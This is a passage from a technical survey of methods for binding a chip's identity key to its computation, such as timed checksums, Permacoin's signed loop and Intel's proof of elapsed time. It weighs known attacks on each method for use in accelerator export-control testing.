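The last option is to restrict the inputs. Each input to the device's function consists of an offset q, which the verifier chooses at random, followed by n bits that a public formula extracts from the checksum. For a given q there are only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the verifier can record all the answers at the factory and later use them to recompute the loop for any memory contents. Each offset is safe to use only once, because the verifier must send it unencrypted and the owner could then record all its answers before it was used again. With n = 20, each offset has about a million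 answers. Recording them takes 75 seconds at the assumed PUF speed, so 1,825 tests would need 38 hours of factory time.

Schulz and colleagues suggest shortening each answer to a single bit, so that a device already in use can generate and send new lists of answers faster. This makes it easier to split the work with a helper, because a helper that can try both values need not wait for the reply. It also reduces the traffic. They estimate that the transfers would take 19 seconds, assuming the helper sends the whole 160-bit checksum at every step. But the formula that extracts the 20 bits is public, so the helper can apply it and send only the result. With a one-bit reply, each step then needs 21 bits, and the whole run about 840,000. The sensor node's radio and cable together could carry that in 2.3 seconds, less than the honest run takes. A designer could restore most of the margin by making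 the key unit accept only the full checksum and extract the 20 bits itself.

Schulz and colleagues would have the device produce the new lists after each successful test. In their first version, the device encrypted the new list using the final checksum as the key. Dries Schellekens noticed that an attacker could record the messages, break into the device's software later, replay the old challenge and recompute that key. The revised version uses the checksum only to authenticate a fresh key exchange. This protects the list from eavesdroppers but not from the device's owner, whose software would handle the new answers before encrypting them. For an export-control test, the answers would have to come from the factory or from hardware that the owner can't read.

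### From a design to a prototype

The 2011 papers describe no hardware implementation. Schulz and colleagues were still looking for a PUF to build into a prototype, and noted that nobody had designed one for such fast access. In 2014 Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *PUFatt*, presented a PUF made from the processor itself and used it to link a timed checksum to one device. Sadeghi and Wachsmann, from the 2011 team, were co-authors.

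The choice of PUF matters because the loop needs thousands of fresh answers per test. Kong and Koushanfar (2014), in related work on processor-based PUFs, distinguish "weak" PUFs, which have only a limited number of challenge-response pairs, from "strong" ones. A weak PUF would soon run out of new answers, and the owner could record them all. Building the PUF into the processor also avoids the connection that a separate component would need, which someone might tap.

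Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues built a proof of concept on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and reported that the approach was effective and practical. The prototype shows that the loop can be built in hardware, but they were targeting embedded and low-cost devices, so it doesn't show that the loop would work at the speed of an accelerator running thousands of threads at once.

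### A timed checksum on a GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapts the timed checksum, without a key, to an Nvidia A100 GPU to let users run sensitive programs on a GPU whose host computer might contain malware. The verifier runs in an enclave on the host's CPU. An enclave is a protected region of a processor whose code outsiders can identify remotely and whose secrets other software can't read. The enclave is a few hundred nanoseconds from the GPU, so network delays hardly affect the timing.

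The main difficulty was keeping the whole GPU busy, since an attacker could use any idle part without slowing the checksum. The checksum runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 groups of processing cores, about 221,000 in all. Together they use every available register, the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. In each pass, a thread uses its current checksum to choose an address, requests the data there, and fills the wait of 250 to 500 clock cycles with additions and shifts that also feed the checksum. At the end, the threads add up their results.

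Nvidia publishes little about its GPUs' native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the format themselves. Their hand-tuned code ran about 230% faster than the same program processed by Nvidia's assembler at its highest optimisation setting.

One run has 100,000 passes of 428 instructions and takes 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The deadline is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, so an honest GPU would miss it about once in 200 runs. Adding one do-nothing instruction to each pass raised the shortest run time to 0.4966 seconds. Detecting one extra instruction in 428 is impressive, though that time is only 0.2 ms past the deadline. Checking the answer takes much longer than producing it. It took 21.6 seconds on an AMD server processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one.

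After the test, the enclave and the GPU set up a shared secret key. The GPU uses its checksum as a password to authenticate its half of the exchange. The password has to stay secret only until the GPU has committed to its half, which happens before anyone else could have computed the checksum. The GPU also needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict, and it gets them by letting threads race to change the same memory locations. Collecting 256 random bits this way takes about 8 ms. Once the key is set up, the GPU accepts only commands that carry a code made with it. For programs that run longer than about 14 ms, this adds less than 5% to the running time, not counting encryption.

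SAGE does not identify a particular chip. Ivanov and colleagues avoid secrets embedded in the hardware because attackers have extracted such secrets before. The shared key lets the enclave recognise the same GPU from one command to the next, but any A100 of the same speed could have passed the test and obtained a key. Signing the result with the identity key would only recreate the naive protocol.

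The design also depends on the machine's owner, because it assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's model and clock speed and that the attacker can change only software. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2022, Ivanov and colleagues considered an attacker with physical access, but not one who attacks the chip itself. If a host contains several GPUs, they recommend testing the fastest first so that it can't help the others. To prevent help from machines elsewhere, they suggest choosing the number of passes so that the slack before the deadline is shorter than the network delay. As configured, the slack is about 2.3 ms, but using an identical A100 located 100 km away would add only 1 ms.

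If every pass included a key operation, then by the delay inequality a split would fail whenever the helper's round trip took longer than one pass, however fast the helper was. A pass takes about 4.9 microseconds, which corresponds to about 500 metres of fibre. Within a rack, where a round trip takes 2.2 microseconds, a helper would need to be about 1.8 times as fast as the A100. The key unit would have to perform about 200,000 key operations a second in sequence, and all 221,000 threads would have to combine their results before each one. Ivanov and colleagues designed their loop to avoid frequent synchronisation because it slows the computation, so the passes might have to be much longer. SAGE covers only about 2 MB of the A100's 40 GB of memory, so a performance test would also need to read far more.

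### Objections to timed checksums

Most of the published attacks concern whether a correct, on-time checksum proves that a device's software is clean. Glenn Wurster described the best known attack in a thesis and a related paper. Processors keep instructions and data in separate small caches, and Wurster showed how to make the two load different contents from the same address. The checksum then reads a clean copy of its own code while the processor runs an altered one. The memory system does the switching, so the checksum loop needs no extra instructions and takes no longer. Jakobsson (2018) writes in *Secure Remote Attestation* that the attack defeated every earlier scheme for processors with separate caches, including Pioneer.

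One defence, from Giffin and colleagues, is to make the checksum code modify itself as it runs. If the processor is running a different copy from the one that the checksum reads, the changes end up in the wrong place and the answer is wrong. SAGE adopted this defence, but a GPU doesn't run a changed instruction until it reloads it, so the loop had to be big enough to overflow the instruction cache, and performance fell to 75% of the peak. Adding an inner loop brought it back to 100%, but the run then took 12.4 seconds and the check took at least 497 seconds, which the paper considered impractical. The deadline test with one extra instruction used the version without self-modifying code, so SAGE has not shown that the tight margin and this defence work together.

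Jakobsson's alternative makes the checksum program as large as the processor's second-level cache, so an attacker who keeps a second version of any part of the program has to push something else out to main memory. On one PowerPC processor, fetching it back takes at least 500 clock cycles, compared with 40 for data in the second-level cache. He calculates that about 4,000 such fetches add half a millisecond, roughly twice the usual variation in delay on a local network.

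Another dispute was about virtual machines, which simulate a whole computer in software and can hide beneath an operating system. Seshadri and colleagues argued that a simulated processor would take longer whenever the checksum read certain status flags. The blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005) objected that this argument relied on unfounded assumptions about modern virtual machines and that VMware's product was a counterexample. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (2009) presented more general attacks, including one that used return-oriented programming, which assembles malicious behaviour from fragments of code already in memory.

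These attacks matter less when the purpose is to bind a key to a computation. The owner of a dead board isn't trying to hide altered code, and the verifier only needs the right answer in time, whichever program produced it. The closest equivalent is for an owner whose chip has lost part of its memory to recalculate the missing blocks whenever the loop needs them. The test can discourage this by making each block depend on many earlier ones, so that recalculating a block is slower than reading it.

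Faster implementations are a bigger worry. Better code on the helper has the same effect in the delay inequality as faster hardware, so a timed test depends on the verifier knowing how fast the computation can run. Seshadri and colleagues say they could not prove their code optimal. Lacking documentation of the processor's internals, they arranged its instructions by trial and error, and found places where they could insert do-nothing instructions without slowing the program. SAGE's code was tuned by hand. If a verifier had instead set the deadline using Nvidia's standard tools, an owner with better programmers would have gained as much time as from using a much newer GPU.

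Ivanov and colleagues cite Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo, who built checksums from polynomials and proved the minimum time and memory needed to evaluate them. Nobody had extended those proofs to GPUs when SAGE appeared, and Ivanov's team left that for future work. They also argue that GPU makers are best placed to write such tests, because they know their own hardware. Until there is a proof for GPUs, a verifier can assume an infinitely fast helper and keep each step shorter than the round trip.

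## Signing every step

Only someone who shares a secret with the chip, or who has recorded its answers in advance, can check a keyed checksum loop. If the chip signs every step instead, anyone with its public key can check the run. Miller and colleagues published a signed loop in 2014 for Permacoin, their storage-based version of Bitcoin. They wanted to stop participants from keeping the secret key at home while a cloud company stored the data. A dead board that signs for a distant accelerator separates the key from the work in the same way.

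### Permacoin's loop

Bitcoin pays participants, called miners, to solve puzzles. A miner makes random guesses until one has a hash below a target. The first to succeed wins newly issued coins and a new round begins, on average every ten minutes. The hashing has no other use. In Permacoin, each guess requires the miner to read blocks of a large public archive, so the miners preserve the archive while they compete. Miller and colleagues calculate that the miners could safely store 208 terabytes, a popular estimate of the size of the Library of Congress's printed collection.

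A hash of the miner's public key determines which blocks that miner must store. If many miners left their blocks with the same cloud company, one failure there could destroy the archive. Each guess therefore alternates between the miner's data and the miner's secret key. The loop uses these quantities:

- F[j] is block j of the archive, and u is the list of the ℓ blocks that this miner must store.
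- puz is a value that changes every round and that nobody can predict.
- pk and sk are the miner's public and secret keys.
- g is the miner's random guess, and H is a hash function.

The miner sets σ₀ to 0 and computes the first address, r₁ = u[H(puz, pk, g) mod ℓ], where "mod ℓ" turns the hash into a position in the list. For each step i from 1 to k, the miner then computes:

- hᵢ = H(puz, pk, σᵢ₋₁, F[rᵢ]). The miner reads the block at the current address and hashes it together with the previous signature.
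- σᵢ = Sign(sk, hᵢ). The miner signs that hash.
- rᵢ₊₁ = u[H(puz, pk, σᵢ) mod ℓ]. The new signature determines the next address.

Nobody can know which block step i + 1 needs until the key has signed step i, and the key can't sign step i until someone has read that step's block. A helper therefore needs a full round trip for every step, whereas in the loop by Schulz and colleagues it could cover two steps with each round trip.

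The finished attempt, called a ticket, contains pk, g, and the block and signature from every step. It also contains a short proof that each block belongs to the archive. These proofs come from a Merkle tree, which hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Someone who has only the root can check any block against a few hashes, one for each level of the tree. To check a ticket, anyone can replay the loop:

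1. Compute r₁ from puz, pk and g, and check that the ticket's first block is the one at that address.
2. Compute h₁ from that block, and use pk to check that σ₁ is a valid signature on h₁.
3. Compute r₂ from σ₁, and continue in the same way to step k.

For a 20-step ticket and a 20-terabyte archive, Miller and colleagues estimate that the ticket takes up about 20 kilobytes and takes about 6 ms to check. The miner has to produce the signatures in order, but the checker receives them all at once and can check the steps in parallel, or check only some of them.

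An accelerator test could use the same loop with the verifier's challenge in place of puz, the chip's memory in place of the archive, and the identity key as sk. The manufacturer would not have to give anyone a copy of the secret key. A customer or a foreign regulator could check the run with the chip's certificate and a way to recompute the memory contents.

### Six thousand round trips

If a miner keeps the key at home and the data in the cloud, each step requires a round trip between them. Miller and colleagues take 45 ms as a typical regional round trip, so an attempt of 6,000 steps involves 4.5 minutes of waiting, almost half of an average ten-minute round. With more than 13,333 steps, the waiting alone takes longer than the round. A miner with a local solid-state drive needs about 30 microseconds (µs) to read a block and up to 15 µs to hash it. By hashing for one attempt while reading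 for another, the machine averages about 30 µs per step, so 6,000 steps take about 0.2 seconds of machine time. By the delay inequality, a helper more than about 3 km away can't keep up with steps that short, however fast it computes.

The 6,000-step chain is only an illustration, though. Miller and colleagues base their estimates of ticket size on 20 steps, because every computer in the network has to download and check each winning ticket. Twenty round trips take 0.9 seconds, which hardly matters in a ten-minute round, so the short chain relies on the price of bandwidth instead of the delay. That price would not deter a chip smuggler, because sending 64 bytes for each of 6,000 steps costs about two millionths of a dollar at the half a cent per gigabyte they assume. A chip verifier can use the long chain because it receives only one transcript per test, which is about 6 megabytes at a kilobyte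 per step.

Even a long chain deters a miner less than you would expect from the 4.5 minutes, because the miner can overlap attempts. In Miller and colleagues' cost estimates, a cloud round trip takes 30 ms and the local work takes 15 µs, so about 2,000 overlapping attempts keep the processor busy and the delay no longer adds to the cost of a step. Remote storage then costs about twice as much per step as a local drive if the miner pays for bandwidth, and less than half as much if bandwidth is free.

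Their answer to this objection is that a slow attempt may not finish before somebody else wins the round. If a step takes time t and rounds last T on average, each step finishes in time with probability p = 1 − t/T. If a step costs c, the expected cost of one completed attempt is

c(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ).

They conclude that thousands of steps would favour local storage even if bandwidth were free, but by this formula the penalty grows slowly. With 6,000 steps of 45 ms, the round ends before about 36% of attempts finish, which raises the average time spent per completed attempt by about 26%. Even with 13,333 steps, more than a third of attempts would finish, because many rounds last longer than average.

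A performance test avoids the problem by timing a single chain against a deadline. A lottery rewards the number of attempts a miner completes per hour, and overlapping raises that number without making any one attempt faster. If an owner used one helper to answer for 2,000 dead boards, the helper could overlap their chains, but every answer would still be late.

### A signature made of random strings

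Miller and colleagues decided against signing each step with RSA, a widely used signature scheme, because RSA signatures take too much computation. They wanted miners to spend money on storage, which preserves the archive, rather than on processors for signing. By their rough calculation, a design that used RSA while miners still spent half their money on storage would have to add half a megabyte to the ticket at every step. A 20-step ticket would then be 10 megabytes, while the average Bitcoin block at the time was about 200 kilobytes.

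They replaced RSA with a scheme that uses only hashing, which they call a floating preimage signature.

1. The miner generates a large number of random strings, which together form the secret key, and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root of the tree is the public key.
2. To sign a message, the miner hashes it and uses the result to select one or more strings that are still secret. The signature consists of those strings and the hashes that connect them to the root.
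3. The checker works out which strings the message selects and confirms that they belong to the tree.

A miner who wins must also sign a payment message to collect the coins. Revealing one string is enough to sign each step of the loop, but the payment signature must be much harder to forge. The payment message therefore selects 4v unused strings, and the miner reveals any v of them. With k steps, the secret key has 2k + 8v strings.

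For example, with 6,000 steps and v = 128, the key has 13,024 strings. Suppose a miner lets a cloud server run the whole attempt and gives it half of the strings. The payment message selects 512 strings, and the server needs 128 of these to sign. It knows about 256, and the chance that it knows fewer than 128 is less than one in 10²⁷. The scheme relies on this lemma, that a server holding half of the strings can also sign the payment and take the reward. An outsider who sees the payment signature can't reuse it for a different payment, because that payment would select a different set of 512 strings, and the chance that this set contains all 128 published strings is less than one in 2¹²⁸.

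A miner who withholds half the strings avoids the theft, but the server must then request about one string every two steps. That takes 3,000 round trips, or 135 seconds at 45 ms each.

The scheme would need two changes to work on an accelerator. A miner publishes strings only after winning, but a chip would publish thousands in every test and soon use up its key. The chip could generate a new tree for each challenge and sign the root with its identity key, which takes only one slow signature per challenge. The key unit would also have to stop after k signatures. Otherwise, the owner could send it a large batch of arbitrary messages before the chain began, collect nearly all the strings in one round trip and pass them to the helper. With the limit, any signatures collected early would leave too few for the chain.

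### Delay and the fear of theft

Delay discourages a miner who keeps the key and rents only the storage. It has no effect on a miner who also gives the cloud company the key, because the company can then run the whole loop on its own machines. Permacoin discourages this by using the same key for the steps and the reward, so the company could take the miner's coins.

Someone who owns both machines has no reason to fear theft of the key. A smuggler with a dead board in Kuala Lumpur and a working accelerator in Shenzhen would lose nothing by copying the key from one to the other. Even if a buyer owned the accelerator, the key controls no money that the buyer could steal. An accelerator test therefore depends on hardware that stops owners from copying their own keys. If the hardware does this, the owner must keep the machine that holds the key involved in the test, and communication between the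 two machines adds delay.

Cryptocurrency research offers some evidence of how well the fear of theft works between strangers. Most Bitcoin miners work in pools, where an operator divides the work and shares the rewards. Each worker sends in near misses as proof of effort, and every guess includes the operator's public key, so a winning guess can pay only the operator. In *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions*, Miller, Shi and colleagues set out to make these pools unsafe for the operator.

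*Provable Security for Cryptocurrencies* (Miller, 2016), a doctoral thesis, gives the full definitions and proofs. In the basic puzzle, each guess selects secret strings from a Merkle tree and wins if the hash of those strings is low enough. A worker without most of the strings has to abandon many guesses or keep asking the operator, who then does much of the work. A worker with enough strings to be useful can also sign a new payment message. If the operator does less than a tenth of the work, the worker can steal a winning solution with probability of about 45% or more.

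The guesses in this puzzle are independent rather than chained, so it does not penalise doing the work far from the key. It contributes a proof that nobody can do most of the work without holding enough of the key to misuse it.

A worker who can steal a solution may still be deterred, because the operator can tell each worker to begin every guess with an agreed string that would identify the thief if a stolen solution appeared. Miller calls a puzzle with this weakness "weakly nonoutsourceable". The strong version lets the thief claim the reward with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the thief has a winning solution without revealing it. Permacoin has the same weakness because a stolen ticket contains the victim's public key. Miller and colleagues proposed a similar fix.

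Later work found other ways around the deterrent. *Bypassing Non-Outsourceable Proof-of-Work Schemes Using Collateralized Smart Contracts* (2020) describes how miners can outsource work despite the risk by using collateral held by a program on the blockchain. *Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain* (2023) finds that none of the existing proposals could provide strong nonoutsourceability in practice. An owner can also lend a key without exposing it. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes enclaves that hold a secret key and let other people use it only under conditions set in advance.

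### Protocols that expose the key of anyone who helps

Distance-bounding protocols use the same deterrent over much shorter distances. They check that a device such as a car key or a payment card is near a reader by timing a rapid exchange of single bits. One nanosecond of extra delay corresponds to 15 cm. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced these protocols in 1993, but a device's dishonest owner could still help an accomplice who stood next to the reader, an attack known as terrorist fraud.

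Some later protocols respond by making the owner's help to an accomplice reveal the owner's secret key, x. Before the timed exchange, the owner's device prepares two bit strings, a and b. String a is fresh for each session, and b is a XOR x. In each round the reader sends a random bit, and the device must immediately return the next bit of a or b, depending on the bit it received. An accomplice who must answer without waiting for the distant owner needs both strings, and XORing them gives x. If the owner supplies only one of the two bits for each round, the accomplice answers correctly three times in four, because the supplied bit is the right one half the time and a guess is right half the time otherwise. The chance of passing 64 rounds is then about one in 100 million.

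These protocols show that even a single session of help can expose the owner's key. This would be harmful for an accelerator, because if both strings passed through software that the owner controls, the owner could calculate the identity key after one test and copy it to any machine. The strings would have to stay inside the key unit, so the protection would come from the hardware and not from the owner's fear of exposing the key.

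In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues ask how a verifier can tell that someone has unrestricted use of a key. Ordinary proofs of knowledge can't establish this, because an enclave, or several computers that each hold part of the key, can produce a valid proof without any single person knowing the key. Their main example is vote-selling, where a voter locks a voting key in an enclave that will sign only ballots for one candidate, then sells that guarantee to a briber. To prevent this, they would require the voter to produce a proof that can't be completed without being able to read the key. One version uses an enclave program that shows the key to its user on request and certifies that it does so. The other requires solving a large puzzle on a Bitcoin mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted inputs, so the work reveals the key to whoever runs the chip.

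An accelerator verifier wants the chip's owner to be unable to pass a test of complete knowledge, because an owner who could pass it could copy the identity key. Kelkar and colleagues also describe "key-coupling", a proof that one person knows two keys. This would not tie a signing unit to an arithmetic unit, because it shows only that the keys have a common owner, and a smuggler who controls both machines can truthfully prove that.

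*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) combines complete knowledge with delay. The prover must compute hashes in sequence, so machines that each hold part of the key must exchange messages repeatedly along the chain. This gives the same security as the mining-chip method with far fewer hashes, and it could run on ordinary hardware. The chain makes sharing a key slow, just as the signing loop makes sharing a computation slow, but it doesn't prevent one machine from holding a complete copy of the key.

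The mining-pool puzzles and complete-knowledge proofs both had a flaw in how they use hash functions. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates practical attacks on both and proposes repaired versions. The original security proofs treat hashing a long input as one indivisible operation, but real hash functions process the input piece by piece, so one machine can hash the beginning and give another only a short intermediate result.

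The order of the hash inputs matters in a signing loop too. Permacoin hashes the previous signature before the data block, so nobody can start hashing the block until the signature exists. If the block came first, a board could hash each block once, keep a 32-byte intermediate result and discard the block. It could then finish the hash when the signature arrived, without reading its memory again.

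### One signature for each message

A cheat can also look for a chain that is easy to compute. Miller considers a miner who stores only part of the required data and may abandon an attempt that needs a missing block. Early in the chain, starting again is cheaper than fetching the block, but later it is not. At the bandwidth prices in the thesis, storing everything was still the best choice. In an accelerator test, the verifier should set the starting point so that the owner can't search for a convenient one. Otherwise, a board that had lost 1% of its memory would need about three tries to find a 100-step chain that avoided the gap.

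Randomised signatures give the owner a similar choice at every step. ECDSA, one of the most common schemes, mixes a new random number into each signature, so a single message has an enormous number of valid signatures, each leading to a different next address. If only a tenth of a board's memory works, the owner can, without a helper, have the chip sign the same hash repeatedly until the next address falls in the working part, which takes ten tries on average. Every signature in the transcript is valid and the replay succeeds, so the verifier wrongly concludes that the whole memory works.

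The chip could calculate the random number from the key and the message, so that the same message always produced the same signature. Many systems already do this, but a verifier can't tell from a signature whether the signer followed the rule. It would have to trust the key unit, which is reasonable if it already trusts the unit to protect the key. With ECDSA, anyone can also turn a valid signature into a second valid one, without the secret key, by changing the sign of one of its two numbers. A board that had lost a tenth of its memory could then choose between two addresses at each step, and would get stuck at about one step in a hundred instead of one in ten. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only one of the two forms.

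A unique signature scheme has only one valid signature for each message, so signing again gains nothing. RSA has this property if the chip prepares the message in a fixed way before signing. The step signatures made of random strings have it too, because the message determines which strings the signer must reveal. When the signer reveals several strings in a step, Miller's version lists them in sorted order, so the signer can't get a new address by rearranging them. The miner can vary the payment signature, but no address depends on it.

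Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced the verifiable random function (VRF) in 1999. The holder of a secret key uses it to calculate an output and a proof for a given input. The output looks random to everyone else until the holder releases it, and anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that the output is the only correct one. In the signing loop, the chip would apply the VRF to hᵢ and use the output to choose the next address.

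The Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force, published a specification for VRFs in 2023 as an informational document, not an internet standard. Its elliptic-curve version has an 80-byte proof on the most common curve, compared with 64 bytes for an ordinary signature, so the proofs for 10,000 steps would need 0.8 megabytes. Producing a proof takes three of the main curve calculations, two of which are a slower kind, while an ordinary signature takes one. The table compares the options, with rough speeds for one core of a server processor. A small security processor would be slower.

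| Key operation at each step | Time | Data per step | One answer per message? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with random numbers | 20 µs | 64 bytes | No | Anyone |
| RSA, 2,048-bit key | 500 µs | 256 bytes | Yes | Anyone |
| Elliptic-curve VRF | 100 µs | 80 bytes | Yes | Anyone |
| Random strings in a Merkle tree | A few µs | About 460 bytes | Yes | Anyone, but the strings run out |
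| HMAC | About 1 µs | 32 bytes or fewer | Yes | Only someone with the key |

With blocks of 1 ms, a VRF would lengthen each step by about a tenth, and the test would catch any helper more than about 100 km away. Catching a helper 3.5 times as fast in the same data centre requires blocks of 25 µs or less. At that length, a VRF would leave the accelerator's arithmetic units idle about 80% of the time, and only the random strings and the HMAC are fast enough. The random strings would need a key unit that can build and protect a new tree for every test. With the HMAC, the manufacturer would have to share a secret with the verifier.

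## Giving the key to a trusted program: Intel's proof of elapsed time

Signing every step still lets the owner use the key to get signatures, and relies on delay to expose a helper. Another approach is to control which program can use the key. Suppose only one known program can sign, and it signs only results it has computed itself. A helper can still compute the right answer, but the owner cannot get it signed. One signature at the end is then enough, and the distance between the two machines no longer matters.

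Intel's proof of elapsed time (PoET) applies this idea to waiting instead of computing. A protected program on each computer in a network signs a certificate only after a random wait. Other researchers have studied PoET's weaknesses in detail, and one group replaced the waiting with useful work.

### Enclaves, attestation and sealing

The protected program runs in an enclave, as the verifier in SAGE does. Intel's enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), appeared in 2015. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner can start, pause or stop the program but can't read or change it.

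In *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures* (2022), Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the SGX features that PoET uses.

- Attestation identifies the program. When an enclave starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. It can then sign a report, called a quote, that contains this hash and any data the program supplies. The signing key stays in the hardware, so anyone who trusts Intel can check that a genuine chip is running exactly that program.
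- Sealing protects the program's stored secrets. The processor derives an encryption key from its own secret and the program's hash, and the program uses this key to save data on an ordinary disk. A different chip or a different program would derive a different key and couldn't read the data. A developer can also choose a looser rule that lets all of the developer's programs on that chip read it.
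- A trusted clock and a counter that only goes up help the program detect tampering with time or with its saved data. The clock is accurate to one second. Each increase of the counter takes 80 to 250 milliseconds.

Together these features can turn a signature into evidence of an event. The program creates a key pair inside the enclave and puts the public key in a quote. Any later signature that matches this public key must have come from that program on that chip. If the program's code signs only after a certain event, the signature proves that the event happened. This proof depends on the code being sound. Anderson (2018) advises in *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* that enclaves be kept as small as possible to limit their exposure to flaws.

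### From registration to wait certificate

Intel built PoET for Hyperledger Sawtooth, a blockchain platform for organisations that share a ledger but don't fully trust each other. The computers in the network, called nodes, must repeatedly agree on who adds the next block of records. Bitcoin does this with a hashing race that uses a great deal of electricity. In PoET, every node draws a random wait time, and the node with the shortest wait wins. Wang and colleagues describe the process as follows.

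1. A new node starts an enclave with the agreed program. The program generates a key pair and seals the secret half.
2. The processor signs a quote that contains the program's hash and the new public key, and the node sends it to the others.
3. The other nodes check the quote and record the public key. They can tell when two quotes come from the same chip, so a second registration replaces the first. The new node can't compete until a set number of blocks has passed, which stops an owner from registering again to get a better draw.
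4. At the start of each round, the program draws a random wait. It calculates the wait from a secret sealing key and the certificate that won the previous round.
5. The program tells the node how long the wait is and stops running. The node waits outside the enclave.
6. When the time is up, the node calls the program again. The program checks the trusted clock and the counter, then signs a wait certificate.
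7. The other nodes check the signature against the recorded public key. The node with the shortest wait adds its block.

The wait in step 4 is the minimum wait minus L × ln(r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1 and L is the target time between blocks multiplied by the estimated number of nodes. With a target of 20 seconds and 100 nodes, L is 2,000 seconds. The waits then average about half an hour, but the shortest of the 100 averages about 20 seconds.

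Sawtooth adds tests in case someone breaks an enclave. Anderson lists a "Z test", which rejects a node that wins too often, and a "K test", which makes a node register again after it has published K blocks.

### Who keeps the time

A certificate from step 6 proves that the known program ran on a genuine chip, that the owner could not control the wait the program drew, and that the chip's trusted clock advanced by at least that wait before the program signed. The other nodes don't need to time anything, but they have to trust every competitor's clock and counter.

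LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Proof of Elapsed Time 2* describes a later, experimental design that needs neither a trusted timer nor a monotonic counter, because SGX programs depend on separate platform services to reach them. The enclave only draws a random duration and signs it. The other nodes enforce the wait by checking a block's arrival time against their own clocks. The signature proves only that a genuine enclave drew that duration, not that anybody waited.

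Some versions of PoET use no enclave. Anderson describes one that simulates the enclave in ordinary software and can tolerate nodes that crash but not nodes that cheat. According to Splinter Community's *Sawtooth PoET*, the group's published engine uses no protected hardware, and an SGX version is "in development".

| Version | Who checks the wait | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted clock in the chip | The enclave | A random draw, and that the wait took place |
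| Duration signed only | The other nodes, with their own clocks | A random draw |
| Simulated enclave | Nobody who can be trusted | Only that someone holds the key |

The later design divides the job much as an accelerator test does, with the key proving identity and an outside clock measuring time. But neither design shows that the processor can compute, so an old chip that can barely run an enclave gets as many certificates as a new one. Zhang, Eyal and colleagues call this the "stale chip problem" in *REM* (2017). They calculate that miners would do better to run farms of cheap, outdated processors that only wait than to use new ones for something useful. The equivalent for accelerators would be a farm of chips that can still sign but no longer compute.

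### Cheating without breaking the enclave

Wang and colleagues assumed that SGX was secure and looked for ways to cheat by controlling only the software around the enclave. They found two flaws in Sawtooth version 1.0.5, demonstrated them on a three-node network, and reported them in June 2019. Version 1.1 fixed both.

One flaw was that the length of the wait depended partly on an address that the node supplied and the other nodes didn't verify. A node could try different addresses and keep the shortest wait. The fix includes the address in the signed certificate, so the other nodes can compare it with the registered key.

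The other flaw was that the program checked the counter, read the clock, and only then increased the counter. Since the owner's software carries messages between the enclave and the clock service, the owner could pause the program between these operations and have several copies pass the same check. Each copy then issued a valid certificate for the same wait. The certificates differed in a random number that affected the next round's draws, so the owner could pick the one that gave the shortest next wait. The fix increases the counter first.

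A third weakness remained after the fixes. A node learns the length of its wait as soon as the program draws it, and the network has to accept certificates for some time in case they arrive late. A node with a short wait can use the extra time to collect more certificates by waiting again, and see what each would give it in the next round. Wang and colleagues estimate that a winning node has time for two certificates in about 73% of cases, three in 53% and four in 40%.

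From these estimates they calculate that, in a network of 100 nodes, a cheat who has just won a round would have a 29% chance of winning the next one instead of 1%. With 1,000 nodes the chance would be 3% instead of 0.1%. These results look too high because the formula for the average treats the three estimated percentages as the chances of collecting exactly two, three or four certificates. The percentages add up to more than 100, so they must be the chances of collecting at least that many. With that corrected, a cheat would collect about six certificates on average and win the next round of a 100-node network about 5% of the time, which is still five times a fair share.

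Their countermeasure, PoETA, hides the length of the wait until it is over. The program reveals only one short random segment of the wait at a time. When a segment ends, the program randomly either issues the certificate or announces another segment. If each segment averages 1/λ seconds and the wait ends after each one with probability θ, the total wait has the same distribution as before, provided that θλ = 1/L. Cheats can no longer preview a draw, although they may learn slightly early that a wait will be long. In simulations, they learned this less than one average segment ahead.

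Shorter segments give more protection but require more calls to the enclave. In a test, the original PoET used 0.4% of the processor's time, while PoETA used 0.7% with nine-second segments and 1.8% with one-second segments. Wang and colleagues also considered keeping a sealed record of past certificates and allowing only one draw per round. This would stop the attacks completely, but the record would grow with the blockchain, and the enclave would need more code, which could have flaws.

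In an accelerator test, the verifier picks the challenge and names the chip that must answer, so the owner has no draws to choose from. But the owner would still control when the protected program runs, what messages reach it and how many copies are running. The program should therefore accept only the challenge from outside. If it accepted a partly finished result, for example to resume after a pause, a helper could supply one.

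### What one broken chip can do

All of this assumes that the enclave is secure. In the basic version of PoET, an attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key, the key that signs its quotes, can claim a very short wait in every round and win them all. Zhang and colleagues call this the "broken chip problem". Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft.

The Z test is meant to notice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security Analysis of Proof-of-Elapsed-Time (PoET)*, give its formula. If a node has won w of m blocks and each node should win a share p, the test calculates

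z = (w − mp) / √(mp(1 − p))

and rejects the block if z exceeds a limit. The suggested limits run from 1.645 to 3.075. In a network of 100 nodes with the highest limit, a broken chip could win 130 of 10,000 blocks instead of its fair 100. Over 1,000 blocks it could win 19 instead of 10, because luck varies more in a short history.

Chen and colleagues asked how many chips an attacker would have to break if the test immediately caught any node whose waits didn't follow the official distribution. Even then, an attacker could make every broken node imitate the luckiest honest node. Any test that rejected the imitators would also reject an honest node with the same record. The attacker takes over the blockchain when the broken nodes together publish more blocks than all the honest ones.

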